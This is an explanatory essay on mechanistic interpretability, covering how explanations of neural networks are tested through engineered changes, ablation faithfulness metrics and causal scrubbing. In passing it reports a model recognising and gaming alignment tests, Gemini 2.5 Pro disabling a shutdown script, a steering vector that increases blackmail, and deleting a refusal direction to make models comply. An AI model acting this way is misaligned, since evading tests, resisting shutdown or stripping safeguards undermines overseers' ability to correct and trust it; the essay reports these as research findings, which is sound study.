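# Testing an explanation of a neural network by what it lets you build

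## What the engineering test asks of an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network's parts produce its outputs. Engineers choose the network's structure and training method, and training then sets its millions or billions of numerical weights, so nobody writes the procedures the network follows. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out how strange it is that researchers can inspect every weight, repeat any computation exactly and intervene anywhere in the network, yet still mostly can't tell how it works.

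An explanation of a neural network describes a mechanism, meaning the parts of the network and the steps by which they produce some behaviour. More narrowly, it may describe a circuit, a subset of components and connections that supposedly implements one behaviour. There is no answer key to check an explanation against, and plausible ones are easy to find. Researchers have found them even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. One way to test an explanation is to ask what it lets somebody build. The engineering test is whether a change derived from the explanation, and specified before anyone tries it, has the predicted effect. The change might be a new training loss, an edit to the weights or a different architecture.

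### The parts of a transformer

Most of the explanations discussed here concern transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it outputs a probability for every possible next token.

Training loss is the number that training reduces. For a language model, it is usually the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. The value of $-\log p$ is 0 when $p$ is 1, about 0.69 when $p$ is one half, and very large when $p$ is near zero. Training makes a very large number of small adjustments to the weights, each in a direction that lowers the loss.

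Inside the network each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in:

$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{MLP}(x)$$

The running vector $x$ is the residual stream. Real transformers also rescale it, but that doesn't matter here. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and these are the only parts that move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights that sum to one over that position and the earlier ones, then adds information from those positions in proportion to the weights. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are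 the layer's neurons.

An activation is the number or vector that a component outputs on a particular input. Because layers only add to the residual stream, a researcher can also add a vector to it while the model runs. Steering means adding a vector along a chosen direction to change the model's behaviour.

To find out whether an activation carries some piece of information, researchers often train a linear probe: a linear model that computes $w \cdot h + b$ from an activation vector $h$ to predict, say, whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require more before they call an activation a representation of some property. First, a probe must be able to find the property. Second, removing the information must hurt the network's performance on the task that needs it. Third,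 in what is already a small piece of engineering, transplanting the information from one input into another must make the network wrongly treat the second input as having the property.

A "feature" is a property that the network represents. Researchers often find features as directions in activation space, spread over many neurons. Because these directions can overlap, a network with a thousand neurons can represent far more than a thousand features, as long as few of them are active at once. This is called superposition. It means that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so labeling a neuron with a single meaning can easily mislead.

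### From an explanation to a change

One explanation of how chat models refuse harmful requests is that a single direction in their activations mediates refusal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) uses this as an example of an explanation that implies a risky prediction. If it is right, deleting that direction should make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Earlier work from the same group confirmed this prediction. If refusal had depended on many separate mechanisms, removing one direction would have left most refusals in place.

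This is prediction, in which someone states beforehand what a change will do. Construction also requires the change to make something work. Nanda and colleagues describe a case of that as well, from a project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin that they supervised. The project studied reasoning models, which are language models that developers have trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. These models often backtrack, breaking off with "Wait" and trying another approach. Venhoff and Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model, token by token, and found that the large disagreements came at the starts of certain sentences, including those that began backtracking. When given the word "Wait", the base model backtracked decently on its own. So perhaps the base model could already backtrack, and the extra training had mostly taught it when to do so.

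They then built a hybrid that should only work if this explanation was right. The base model wrote the text, and the reasoning model determined when to apply a steering vector that pushed the base model to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. If the extra training had mainly added new skills, there would have been little in the base model for the steering vector to activate.

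Being able to predict how a model will behave doesn't guarantee being able to build something with that knowledge. Someone may correctly predict that removing a component will ruin a model's arithmetic without knowing how to improve the arithmetic. To improve it, they would need to know what else the component does and which other parts rely on it. People also fairly often find changes that work with hardly any explanation of why, which leads to the first serious objection below.

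### Where the criterion comes from

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, argued for the engineering test in a 2023 series of blog posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. He complained that researchers kept treating hypotheses as conclusions. Suppose an image synthesised to excite a neuron in an image classifier looks like dogs. Calling the neuron a dog neuron on that basis is just intuition. Showing that it responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs is better, but a neuron could pass that check while doing something much more complicated. Casper was satisfied only if removing the neuron destroyed the network's ability to classify dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of pictures, and left the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

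On this view, an interpretation is useful if it helps someone predict how a network will handle unusual inputs, edit the network, or replace it with a simpler reverse-engineered program. Casper and colleagues built a benchmark to test the first of these uses. They took image classifiers with trojans, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave, and measured how often each of nine interpretability methods helped people pick out the right trigger in a multiple-choice test. Even with the better methods, people succeeded less than half the time on average.

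In an interview that year with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Casper gave a more modest reason for preferring applications. He said that exploring what networks do can be very valuable, but that it is hard to tell whether it was until someone applies the knowledge. Benchmarks and real uses provide evidence of that value, though the evidence is sometimes unclear. Casper wanted interpretability researchers to do more applied work than they were then doing, but not to do only that.

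The interpretability team at Google DeepMind reached a similar view with more difficulty. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The team measured progress by how well the rewriting preserved the original, and this measure improved. But in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda admitted to having learned little from the first half of 2024. The team learned more once it tried sparse autoencoders on tasks. They were good for finding hypotheses that nobody had thought of, but simple probes and steering vectors worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or manipulate.

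Nanda and colleagues concluded from this experience that researchers who offer a method have to compare it with simpler methods, while those who offer understanding have to make a non-trivial prediction that comes true, but don't have to outperform other methods. They add that the prediction should concern behaviour and avoid the field's own vocabulary. For example, finding that a vector built from test-related prompts increases blackmail when added to a model is better evidence than finding that some feature is "causally meaningful".

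They are laxer than the engineering test in one respect, because they let researchers choose the validating task after exploring the model, to fit the findings. That is a sensible way to run a project, but it weakens the evidence, because somebody who knows a model well can usually think of a task that will make their explanation look good. Choosing the task late does less harm if nobody yet knows what the result will be.

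In the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (May 2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues turn the demand into a standard for the whole field. They count interpretability work as actionable if its insights inform actions toward goals outside interpretability, and they define an action as a decision that someone would not otherwise have taken. They grade actionability on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness runs from a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" to an exact specification with implementation details. Validation runs from an untested idea to systematic measurement of the outcome. A paper can be high on one scale and low on the other, for instance if it proposes a precise change that nobody has tried.

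For actions that modify a model, they list four things to measure:

- whether the change beats ordinary alternatives such as prompting or fine-tuning
- whether intervening on the components named in the explanation has the predicted effect
- whether the finding carries over to other models, inputs and scales
- whether unrelated behaviour stays intact

The engineering test should compare interpretability methods with methods from outside the field. Interpretability researchers have tended to compare their methods only with one another, but prompting and fine-tuning often did better in AxBench, a recent benchmark for steering. Explanations can also lead to actions such as a radiologist overriding a diagnosis or a regulator demanding an audit. The engineering test covers only changes to the network or its training, where the link between explanation and outcome is tighter and easier to check.

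Two of the same researchers also worked on *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared the same month and calls for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could in principle prove it wrong. It is reproducible if it picks out the same mechanism across repeated runs and holds up on inputs unlike those that suggested it. It is predictive if it specifies what should happen under conditions nobody has tried yet.

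Their worked example shows why the last demand is necessary. A model translates English into Spanish, which marks gender, and renders "the doctor" as the masculine *el doctor*. Researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine form. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. Then "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit the data equally well, and more data of the same sort won't separate them. The difference matters when deciding whether to suppress the neuron. If it detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, and suppressing the neuron might remove a bias. If it detects men, suppressing it would damage the model's handling of sentences that state the gender outright. Researchers can settle which repair to make only by testing an input on which the two explanations disagree, such as a female doctor.

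Lee and colleagues grade four common families of methods against their three demands, and none passes all three. Probes do best, with a clear pass on reproducibility and a "maybe" on the other two. Sparse autoencoders get a "maybe" on falsifiability and prediction but fail on reproducibility, partly because their features depend on the training data. In one case, a refusal feature found on chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

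### Objections

People often build working things without understanding them, and interpretability researchers' favourite success story is an example. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour was zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team took the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted that vector while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then reappeared at a rate of about 8%. Nanda and colleagues stress how incomplete the team's understanding was, and conclude that useful work doesn't need deep understanding.

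The engineering test involves using an explanation to make a change. A change that works without an explanation doesn't undermine the test, but it doesn't support any explanation either, however useful it is. It does show that a working change alone is poor evidence that its maker understood anything.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) argues that understanding is worth the trouble. Gao compares an unexplained fix to toggling vaguely relevant settings in broken software until it runs again. Such a fix may hold for years or fail tomorrow without warning. Someone who knows why a fix works has at least some idea of which future changes would break it. Gao would rather measure understanding directly, with methods such as causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if a hypothesis is right and checks how much of the network's performance remains.

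The opposite worry is that people can understand things they cannot alter. Astronomers understood the moons of Jupiter long before anyone could send a camera there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability to a physicist's study of the weather, where the aim is to understand, to predict and "possibly even steer", and they are right to be tentative about steering. But the engineering test accepts predictions, including predictions that a given change will fail. Neural networks also aren't much like the weather, because researchers can change any activation or weight to arbitrary precision and rerun the whole system from the same starting point. There is therefore far less reason to leave an explanation of a network untested by intervention.

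A failed edit counts against an explanation only to the extent that the explanation implied the edit would succeed. Nanda and colleagues mention self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables one of them. An explanation may therefore be right about which component does a job even if editing that component achieves nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that an account precise enough for crude interventions can fall well short of what a guarantee about the model's behaviour would require.

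David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, objects to the whole emphasis on payoff. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), the published version of a talk answering Nanda's post, presents Galileo as the model scientist. Galileo improved the spyglass with lenses of Murano glass and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles off. The senators saw its military value and doubled his salary. Then he turned the instrument on the sky, with no practical reason to look there, and found evidence that changed how people understood the universe. Bau thinks that machines that reason put this generation in a similar position, and that researchers should ask what thinking is even if nothing useful comes of it. A reader objected in the comments that Galileo had not been idle, but had worked for years on the great questions of the day. Bau agreed and revised the essay.

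Orgad and colleagues summarize the argument as saying that nobody can yet predict which techniques will yield actionable insights. They don't dispute it, and they want the field to be judged by actionability without requiring every paper to meet that standard immediately. Nanda and colleagues object a little more strongly. They grant that undirected work may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and report disagreement within their own team about how much of it to do, but they expect researchers to drift toward it anyway because it is more fun. They suggest exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that would show whether the insight is real.

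Bau's case is strong as advice about what to study, but weaker as an objection to the engineering test, which applies only once somebody claims to have explained something. Galileo's curiosity needed no justification, but the conclusions drawn from the moons of Jupiter needed evidence, which they had. Bau's argument does show that a finding isn't false or worthless just because no one has built anything with it yet.

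### Useful and true

An explanation can be useful without being true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for explanations that supply useful rules of thumb without referring to anything real inside the network, but they don't count these as mechanistic. A mechanistic explanation, in their view, must trace a continuous causal chain from input to output in terms of things that exist in the model, and it must be possible for a test to refute it. Correlation is not enough, since ice cream sales rise and fall with shark attacks, but stopping the sales would not prevent attacks.

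An explanation can be faithful to a model in two senses. It is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too, meaning that at each layer $i$, the activations $s_i$ that the explanation implies are close to the model's real activations $x_i$. For example, two programs can sort the same list by different methods, and someone who looks only at the sorted list can't tell them apart, but editing the third step can reveal the difference. Similarly, changing a network's internals can distinguish explanations that agree on every ordinary input.

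True explanations can be useless as well, as Nanda observes, so neither property is a stand-in for the other, and different results bear on each. Suppose that a change derived from an explanation beats a well-written prompt. That shows the change is worth having. It says little about whether the explanation is correct, which depends on what other explanations would have led one to expect. Write $E$ for the explanation, $R$ for a rival and $S$ for the success of the change. By Bayes' rule,

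$$\frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(R \mid S)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(S \mid R)}$$

Suppose the change had a 90% chance of working if $E$ is true. If it had an 80% chance under the rival, its success multiplies the odds in favour of $E$ by only 1.125. If it had a 10% chance under the rival, success multiplies the odds by nine, and failure would have divided them by nine. The formula doesn't include how well prompting works, so a change can work less well than a simple prompt and still be excellent evidence about how the network works, or work better and be poor evidence.

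### Five questions for any claimed success

1. Did the change come out of the explanation, and did someone specify it before trying it? Order matters because of the attempts that nobody reports. If each of twenty arbitrary changes has a 5% chance of appearing to work, the chance that at least one of them does is about 64%, and an explanation written afterwards will fit the winner very well.

2. Would a rival explanation, or no explanation at all, have suggested the same change? Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso found features that seemed to track whether a model had facts about a person or thing. Steering with them made the model invent answers about unknown subjects, or plead ignorance on easy questions. Nanda and colleagues, who supervised the work, concede that there are many ways to find a vector that disturbs a model's "I don't know". They think this one meant something because the search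 that found it made no reference to refusing.

3. Was there a matched control? A large enough push on the residual stream in almost any direction will alter what a model writes, so a steering result needs a random direction of equal size beside it. A new loss or architecture needs a comparison model with the same data, parameter count and training time. Without one, the extra parameters may be doing the work.

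4. Did the change beat simple baselines? Google DeepMind researchers once investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through a list of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, saw that it was treating the order to finish the problems and the order to allow shutdown as a conflict, and added a line to the prompt giving shutdown priority. The model then complied every time. An elaborate edit to the weights would have had that one line to beat. This question bears on usefulness, and an explanation offered purely as understanding can survive a "no".

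5. Did it work by the predicted mechanism, without damage elsewhere? The Sonnet 4.5 result has a loose end of this kind. The subtracted vector was meant to suppress recognition of tests, but it might also have carried concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case it would have caused the very conduct that it seemed to uncover. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened, and say that anyone using the method should check. Damage elsewhere is easier to look for, by running the changed model on standard tests of unrelated abilities. A change that reaches its target and degrades everything around it suggests that the component had other jobs which the explanation left out.

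## Ablation faithfulness and causal scrubbing

Researchers rarely test an explanation of a neural network by using it to build something. More often, they disable the parts of the finished model that shouldn't matter if the explanation is correct, and check whether the behaviour persists.

A much-studied example is how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", and the model prefers the correct name to the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that a name has already appeared, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and "name movers" near the end of the network copy the remaining name. Wang and colleagues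 tested this account by disabling all the other attention heads and checking whether the model could still choose the correct name.

### What to put in place of an activation

Later layers use a component's output, so disabling the component means replacing that output with other numbers. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with its average over a set of reference inputs, and resampling ablation with the component's output on a different input, picked at random.

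Suppose a component outputs 10 for a singular subject and 12 for a plural one, and a later layer subtracts 11 and uses the sign. Replacing the output with zero gives −11 after the subtraction, which is eleven times the size of the usual −1 or 1 and could break computations unrelated to grammar. Replacing it with the mean, 11, gives 0, which removes the information, but the component never outputs 11 either. Resampling gives 10 or 12, which are both normal outputs, but the value is wrong about half the time.

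Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they used mean ablation instead. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies among the inputs being averaged. Every sentence in their task repeats a name, so averaging over those sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names.

*Causal Scrubbing*, a December 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling. When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would run equally well without it. Resampling replaces the component's output with a randomly chosen real activation, which has all the usual statistical properties of that output but no connection to the current input.

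The choice between mean ablation and resampling can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a network has a spare part that takes over whenever the main part's output becomes constant. Mean ablation triggers the spare part, so the main part looks useless. Resampling gives the main part an output that looks normal but is wrong, so the spare part stays inactive and performance drops.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also lists adding random noise to the input and optimal ablation, which uses the constant that increases the model's loss the least. The choice matters because the methods give different scores. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports new scores for the Mary-and-John circuit under several methods. Resampling gave systematically lower scores than using means did. Scores also changed when the researchers ablated connections between components instead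 of the components themselves, and they rose steadily with the number of reference sentences in the average. A circuit's faithfulness score is therefore relative to the method used to disable everything else.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit is left intact. Completeness measures how much survives when the circuit is the only thing removed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define them as

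$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\bar{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of performance averaged over the data, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit with everything else ablated, $\bar{C}$ is the model with only the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. Researchers often use the logit difference for $m$. A logit is the score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, somewhat confusingly, a completeness of 0.

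Here is an example with invented numbers. The whole model has a logit difference of 4.0, which falls to 0.5 with everything ablated. The circuit alone gets 3.3, and the model without the circuit gets 1.9. Then

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{3.3-0.5}{4.0-0.5} = 0.8, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{1.9-0.5}{4.0-0.5} = 0.4$$

The circuit alone can do 80% of the task, and the rest of the network can do 40% of it without the circuit. These add up to more than 100%, which suggests that the network has two ways of doing part of the task. Wang and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2 small. Certain "backup" heads normally contribute little, but start copying the right name when the researchers ablate the usual name-mover heads. Measuring only faithfulness could miss these backup heads.

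Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the logit of the right answer, perhaps because hedging prevents large losses when the model is wrong. If a circuit without these heads gets a logit difference of 4.7, its faithfulness is 1.2, but it isn't clear whether that makes it a better circuit.

According to Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, the answer depends on the purpose, and researchers have been using one word for two measurements. Some want the parts that help the model succeed. Others want every part that affects the outcome, including the harmful ones. Mueller and colleagues therefore score methods in two ways:

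$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the network's connections, and $f$ is that circuit's faithfulness. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better when higher, while the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is best at zero. Circuits with a faithfulness of 1.2 therefore improve a method's CPR but worsen its CMD. Both integrals cover all circuit sizes, so choosing a favorable size can't improve a method's score. The benchmark approximates the integrals using ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections.

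MIB covers four tasks, including the Mary-and-John one, and uses resampling from matched inputs. It also includes one model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, so a proposed circuit can be compared with the correct one. The methods that did best at finding circuits either estimate each component's effect from gradients or learn a mask over the components. In a separate part of the benchmark, on finding where a network stores a given variable, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the raw numbers in the activation vector. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several circuit-finding methods improved results, as did discarding components whose contribution was unstable.

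The choice of units also affects how large a circuit must be. Arora and colleagues built circuits for subject-verb agreement in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B out of individual MLP neurons, and about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits built from the MLP layers' outputs, one step later in the computation, had to be about a hundred times larger. This result is unusually clean, and the task is simple. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that circuits typically explain 60–80% of behavioural variance.

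### How causal scrubbing works

A faithful circuit contains the right parts, but its score doesn't show what the parts do. Two researchers could agree on the same 26 heads and tell different stories about them, and ablating everything else would give both the same score. Causal scrubbing tests the story too. A hypothesis consists of three things:

- a model graph $G$, which lays out the network's computation as nodes joined by arrows and ends in the quantity to explain, usually the loss
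- an interpretation graph $I$, a simpler computation that a person can read
- a correspondence $c$, which matches each node of $I$ to a different node of $G$, so that wherever $I$ has an arrow, $G$ has one too

Under the hypothesis, any node of $G$ without a partner in $I$ is irrelevant to the behaviour.

Redwood Research gives the example of a network that takes in three numbers. Nodes A, B and C feed into node D, which determines the output. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, D represents whether at least one of them is, and C and the third number don't matter.

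A should mean the same thing on the inputs (5,6,7) and (8,0,4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. A researcher running the network on (5,6,7) can therefore replace A's activation with the one from (8,0,4), and the output should stay about the same. The researcher can also replace D's activation, because each input has at least one number greater than 3 in the first two places. B's activation can't be replaced this way, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.

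Under the hypothesis, we can also replace anything irrelevant with its value on any input. This includes C's activation, as well as the second and third numbers where they feed into A, because only the first number should matter there.

The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as it can in a single run, working backwards from the output:

1. Pick a random input from the dataset, say (5,6,7).
2. For D, pick a random input on which D should have the same value, say (8,0,4).
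3. For A, pick a random input that agrees with (8,0,4) about whether the first number is greater than 3, say (9,1,2). For B, pick one that agrees with (8,0,4) about the second number, say (1,2,6). For C, pick any input.
4. Run A with 9 as its first number and with second and third numbers from an unrelated input. Run B in the same way, with 2 as its second number.
5. Run D on the resulting activations of A, B and C, and record the loss against the original label.

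On (5,6,7), A and B should both have represented "yes". In the scrubbed run B represents "no", but A's "yes" is enough, so the output should still be right if the hypothesis is. In a deeper network, the algorithm repeats step 3 at each layer until it reaches the inputs. After many runs, the researchers compute how much performance remains:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{shuffled}}}{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{shuffled}}} \times 100\%$$

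$L_{\text{model}}$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the average loss with the swaps, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the inputs, which makes the labels unrelated to the network's outputs.

### The bracket checker

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers had already worked out an explanation using less formal methods. They thought three heads pass the important information to the output. Two are counting heads, which check that the string has as many opening as closing brackets and that it starts with an opening one. The third is a depth head, which checks that no bracket closes before it opens.

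The explanation also included more detailed claims. The counting heads supposedly read only the first position in the string, where an earlier head has stored the proportion of opening brackets. The depth head supposedly reads every position and checks whether the nesting depth there, counted from the right, is negative.

| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| What the three heads tell the output | 93% |
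| The same, plus how the counting heads work | 88% |
| The same, plus how the depth head works | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

More specific hypotheses score lower because they permit more swaps. Under the broadest hypothesis, the depth head's whole activation comes from a single real string, so every step of the head's computation stays intact, including any that the researchers don't know about. Once they also specify how the head works, each position it reads may come from a different string, and any unknown step that relied on those positions belonging together will fail. The full hypothesis combines pieces of up to 51 inputs in one run, 42 of them feeding the depth head alone. The errors also compound, since the extra claims lower the score by 5 and 9 points separately but by 21 points together.

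So an explanation that recovers 93% isn't necessarily better than one that recovers 72%. A single-node hypothesis that the network outputs whatever it outputs would recover 100%. The percentages are informative only if we also know how much detail was tested. Redwood Research took the 72% as a sign that the explanation was subtly wrong in several ways. The same method exposed gaps in the accepted account of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in text.

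### How a false hypothesis can pass

In 2023, other researchers tested causal scrubbing on small hand-written programs whose workings they already knew. It often did well. For a program that added four digits in a particular order, they tried all 24 possible orders as hypotheses, and the scrubbed loss was generally higher the further a hypothesis was from the truth. But they also found false hypotheses that got perfect scores.

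Their clearest example is a program that should add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1. The program adds all of them correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. To test the false hypothesis that the program ignores the last number, causal scrubbing replaces that number at random. Half the time the replacement is the same and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time a 1 becomes −1, which cancels the program's mistake and brings the error down to 0. In the remaining quarter, a −1 becomes 1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis "recovers" 100% of the performance.

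Gains can cancel losses in this way only if the model already makes mistakes, since swaps can't improve a perfect answer. The bracket checker's loss was 0.0003, so cancellation probably had little effect on its scores. A language model predicting ordinary text is often wrong, so cancellation could be a serious problem there.

A hypothesis can also pass falsely if it computes the right function in the wrong way. One program took two positive numbers and checked whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$. The hypothesis was that it checked whether $x_0 > x_1$. The two checks always give the same answer, so every swap that the hypothesis permits is harmless, even though the hypothesis omits the two reciprocals that the program computes. Someone could easily conclude, wrongly, that the program compares the numbers directly.

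One of the method's designers replied in the comments that this happens only when the interpretation graph treats the whole computation as one node. If somebody claims that a network sorts a list by quicksort and gives each step of quicksort its own node, scrubbing will reject the claim if the network really uses mergesort. That is correct, but it relies on whoever writes the hypothesis to break the computation into steps.

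To deal with cancellation, the same designer suggested scoring a hypothesis by the set of permitted swaps that makes it look worst, instead of by the average over all of them. If the hypothesis is true, none of the swaps should do harm, so an adversary may choose them. In the program above, the adversary would turn every −1 into a 1 and raise the error well above 2. One of the testers agreed that this would deal with their main examples, but pointed out that a worst-case score is a less informative measure of how wrong a hypothesis is.

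Comparing the scrubbed model with the original on each input separately would also expose cancellation. The designer objected that a model's behaviour is partly noise, so an explanation of why it does well on average shouldn't have to account for every random error. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain the average, but an engineer who wants to change how the model handles particular inputs also needs an explanation of its behaviour on those inputs.

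The designer also regretted describing causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses, and would rather have said that it computes one very strong prediction of a hypothesis, which researchers can then compare with what happens. A failed prediction counts against the hypothesis, but a successful one doesn't rule out other hypotheses that make the same prediction.

Redwood Research had already listed some of these limitations. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, scrubbing can't distinguish detectors of the two, so the translation model's "doctor" neuron could be mistaken for a "man" neuron. Scrubbing also can't handle properties so rare that no other input in the dataset shares them. And because it allows a swap only when two values match exactly, it is awkward to use with continuous quantities.

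### Chance and dead salmon

All these scores are averages over a sample of inputs and swaps, and researchers often report them without error bars. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the problem as one of ordinary statistics. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple bound guarantees an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, with probability $1-\delta$, after

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

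independent trials. At 95% confidence, that is 738 trials for a margin of 0.05 and more than 18,000 for a margin of 0.01. The bound holds only if somebody fixes the number of trials in advance. A researcher who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good needs intervals that remain valid at every look, which Asiaee supplies. A version that exploits low variance needs 10 to 30 times fewer trials in the experiments.

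Asiaee applied these intervals to the Mary-and-John task. The test starts with a corrupted prompt and pastes in a few heads' activations from the intact one. Pasting in 13 heads restored about 97% of the behaviour, and three name movers alone restored about 96%, with a margin of about half a percentage point. But three heads can't be the whole mechanism, because earlier heads have already determined which name to copy on the intact prompt, and the name movers' activations contain the result. Asiaee states explicitly that the method measures a score reliably but doesn't show that the score captures the right thing.

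The result also depends on how many units the test swaps. In another experiment, Asiaee compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then swapped activations between images in both versions. When each unit had a 10% chance of being part of a swap, the best compressed network agreed with the original 99% of the time. At a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69%.

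Error bars don't help if a method finds explanations where there are none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" brain activity, because the standard analysis made too many comparisons without correcting for them. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem and propose a control. Run the same method on copies of the network with random weights, and compute

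$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random copies that score at least as well}\}}{B+1}$$

where $B$ is the number of copies. They tried this with linear probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, by a wide margin. Against 20 random copies, none of the layers did significantly better. Probes for parts of speech survived the comparison, but only in the middle layers. With 20 copies the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so a layer passes at the usual threshold only if it beats every single copy.

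Méloux and colleagues call this a very low bar, and they think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network. If a network has two parallel routes and either is enough, a circuit containing either route alone has perfect faithfulness. Completeness helps here, because removing one route leaves the performance intact and gives a score of 1 instead of 0, but it doesn't help when the explanations disagree about what the parts compute.

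### Comparison with the engineering test

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote *Causal Scrubbing*, later concluded that its main contribution was negative, in that it showed explanations to be bad. This helped persuade Redwood Research to give up interpretability. Shlegeris now thinks that people who work with model internals should measure success on practical tasks and not bother with faithfulness. Another researcher replied that scrubbing had worked decently on toy models, and that an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

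Ablation already changes a network, so the engineering test differs from it in degree. In causal scrubbing, the change should have little effect if the hypothesis is true. A related method, the interchange intervention, tests whether a change produces a specific new output. Stanford AI Lab explains it with a network that adds three numbers, supposedly by adding the first two and then the third. On (4,5,6), the intermediate sum is 9. Putting that activation into a run on (1,3,5) should change the output from 9 to 9 + 5 = 14. A specific new output is harder to get by accident than an unchanged one. Still, the weights and the dataset stay the same, and the hypothesis doesn't predict what a different network would learn.

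Predictions can also concern changes to the input. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. For example, if a model makes a coding error because a parameter's name is misleading, renaming the parameter should prevent the error. Agents with tools that read the model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder, predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. The tools described what was in the prompt and what the model was doing, but almost never how one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of these behaviours were simple, and that the tools may do better on complicated ones.

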